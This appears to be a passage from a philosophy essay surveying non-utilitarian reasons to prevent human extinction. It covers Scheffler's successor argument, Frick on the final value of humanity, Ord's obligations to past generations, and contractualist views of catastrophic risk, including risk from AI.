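Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the value of our own lives depends on having successors. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more people are born. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that will take decades to develop might well give up. Scheffler thinks many people would also lose heart in projects with no obvious connection to the future, such as writing or scholarship.

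This view explains well why extinction would be bad for people who see it coming. But a cancer researcher needs successors for perhaps a few centuries, and hardly anyone despairs because the Sun will one day make Earth uninhabitable. Whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24 makes no difference on this view. Survival is therefore one very important goal among others, worth about as much as the projects that depend on it. The view also gives people reason to care about slow breaks in continuity, such as the loss of a language or a scientific tradition. It implies that a civilisation of happy AIs with no interest in our projects would be little comfort.

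The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, so our descendants may face a conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) considers the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not just for the happiness it contains. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to survive but needn't want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, people can have a strong reason to keep humanity going without having any reason to fill the galaxy with people.

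How much money this justifies depends on how humanity's value compares with that of individual lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work cuts the risk by one in a trillion, and the same money spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. For the two to be equally good, extinction has to be as bad as 25 billion deaths. Present people account for 8 billion of those, so humanity's survival would have to be worth another 17 billion lives. That figure isn't absurd, but we can't judge from the view alone whether it is too high or too low.

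It is also unclear what has to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves this question open. If what matters is art, science and moral thought, AIs might carry them on, and a human population that had lost them might not be worth much. If the species itself matters, even wonderful AI successors would be no substitute.

According to Queen's University, Owen Clifton argues that the utilitarian view can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since a dystopia may contain more net happiness. For example, 10^14 barely happy lives worth 1 each contain twice as much happiness as 10^12 superb lives worth 50 each. He considers whether the value of rational activity explains the difference better. On such an account, preventing permanent tyranny could matter as much as preventing extinction.

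In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord adds an argument from obligations to the past. People today inherited their languages, medicine and institutions from about 100 billion predecessors. They can't repay the dead, but they can pass the inheritance on, and a generation that destroyed it would fail everyone who built it. Ord also suggests that humanity as a whole can have virtues and vices. On this view, a civilisation that runs a one in six risk of ruin in a single century lacks prudence and patience, like a reckless teenager.

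Past people wanted incompatible things, and many expected the world to end soon, so it is hard to say exactly what we owe them. But most people accept that they shouldn't wreck what others worked to leave them. These reasons support doing much more than the world does now, but they don't settle whether to spend 0.1% of GDP or 10%. They also apply more strongly to some dangers than to others. A society that builds a weapon or an AI it can't control is reckless and betrays its predecessors, but one destroyed by an asteroid despite sensible precautions is guilty of neither. In the expected-value argument, by contrast, a percentage point of risk counts the same whatever its source.

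### What would a contractualist object to?

People whom a catastrophe would kill, injure or terrify could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. It is much less clear that people who will never exist could reject anything, and the loss of civilisation in itself gives no particular person a complaint. A contractualist who accepts this will object to nearly every way humanity might actually die out, but not to extinction as such. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the only complaints would come from people who suffered as the population shrank.

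In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes equivalence views, on which the badness of extinction depends only on how it happens, from further-loss views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss. The contractualism just described is an equivalence view. It implies that a nuclear war killing 99% of people is almost as bad as one killing everyone, so it gives no special priority to refuges or to preventing the catastrophes most likely to be permanent.

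Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that contractualists needn't exclude possible people. Even if existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it may still be good for them, and they may have some claim to it. But that claim could be much weaker than an existing person's claim to stay alive, and without aggregation, 10^14 weak claims don't automatically add up to a strong one.

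A contractualist would probably say that living people are entitled to protection from catastrophe, much as they are to protection from fires and floods. She might spend less on it than Shulman and Thornley recommend, because saving one patient who will otherwise certainly die can take priority over slightly reducing everyone's risk, as in Curran's volcano example. But if the risk from AI is 5% or more, each person's complaint against those who create it is serious on its own, and she can demand strict limits on what they build without counting anyone who hasn't been born.
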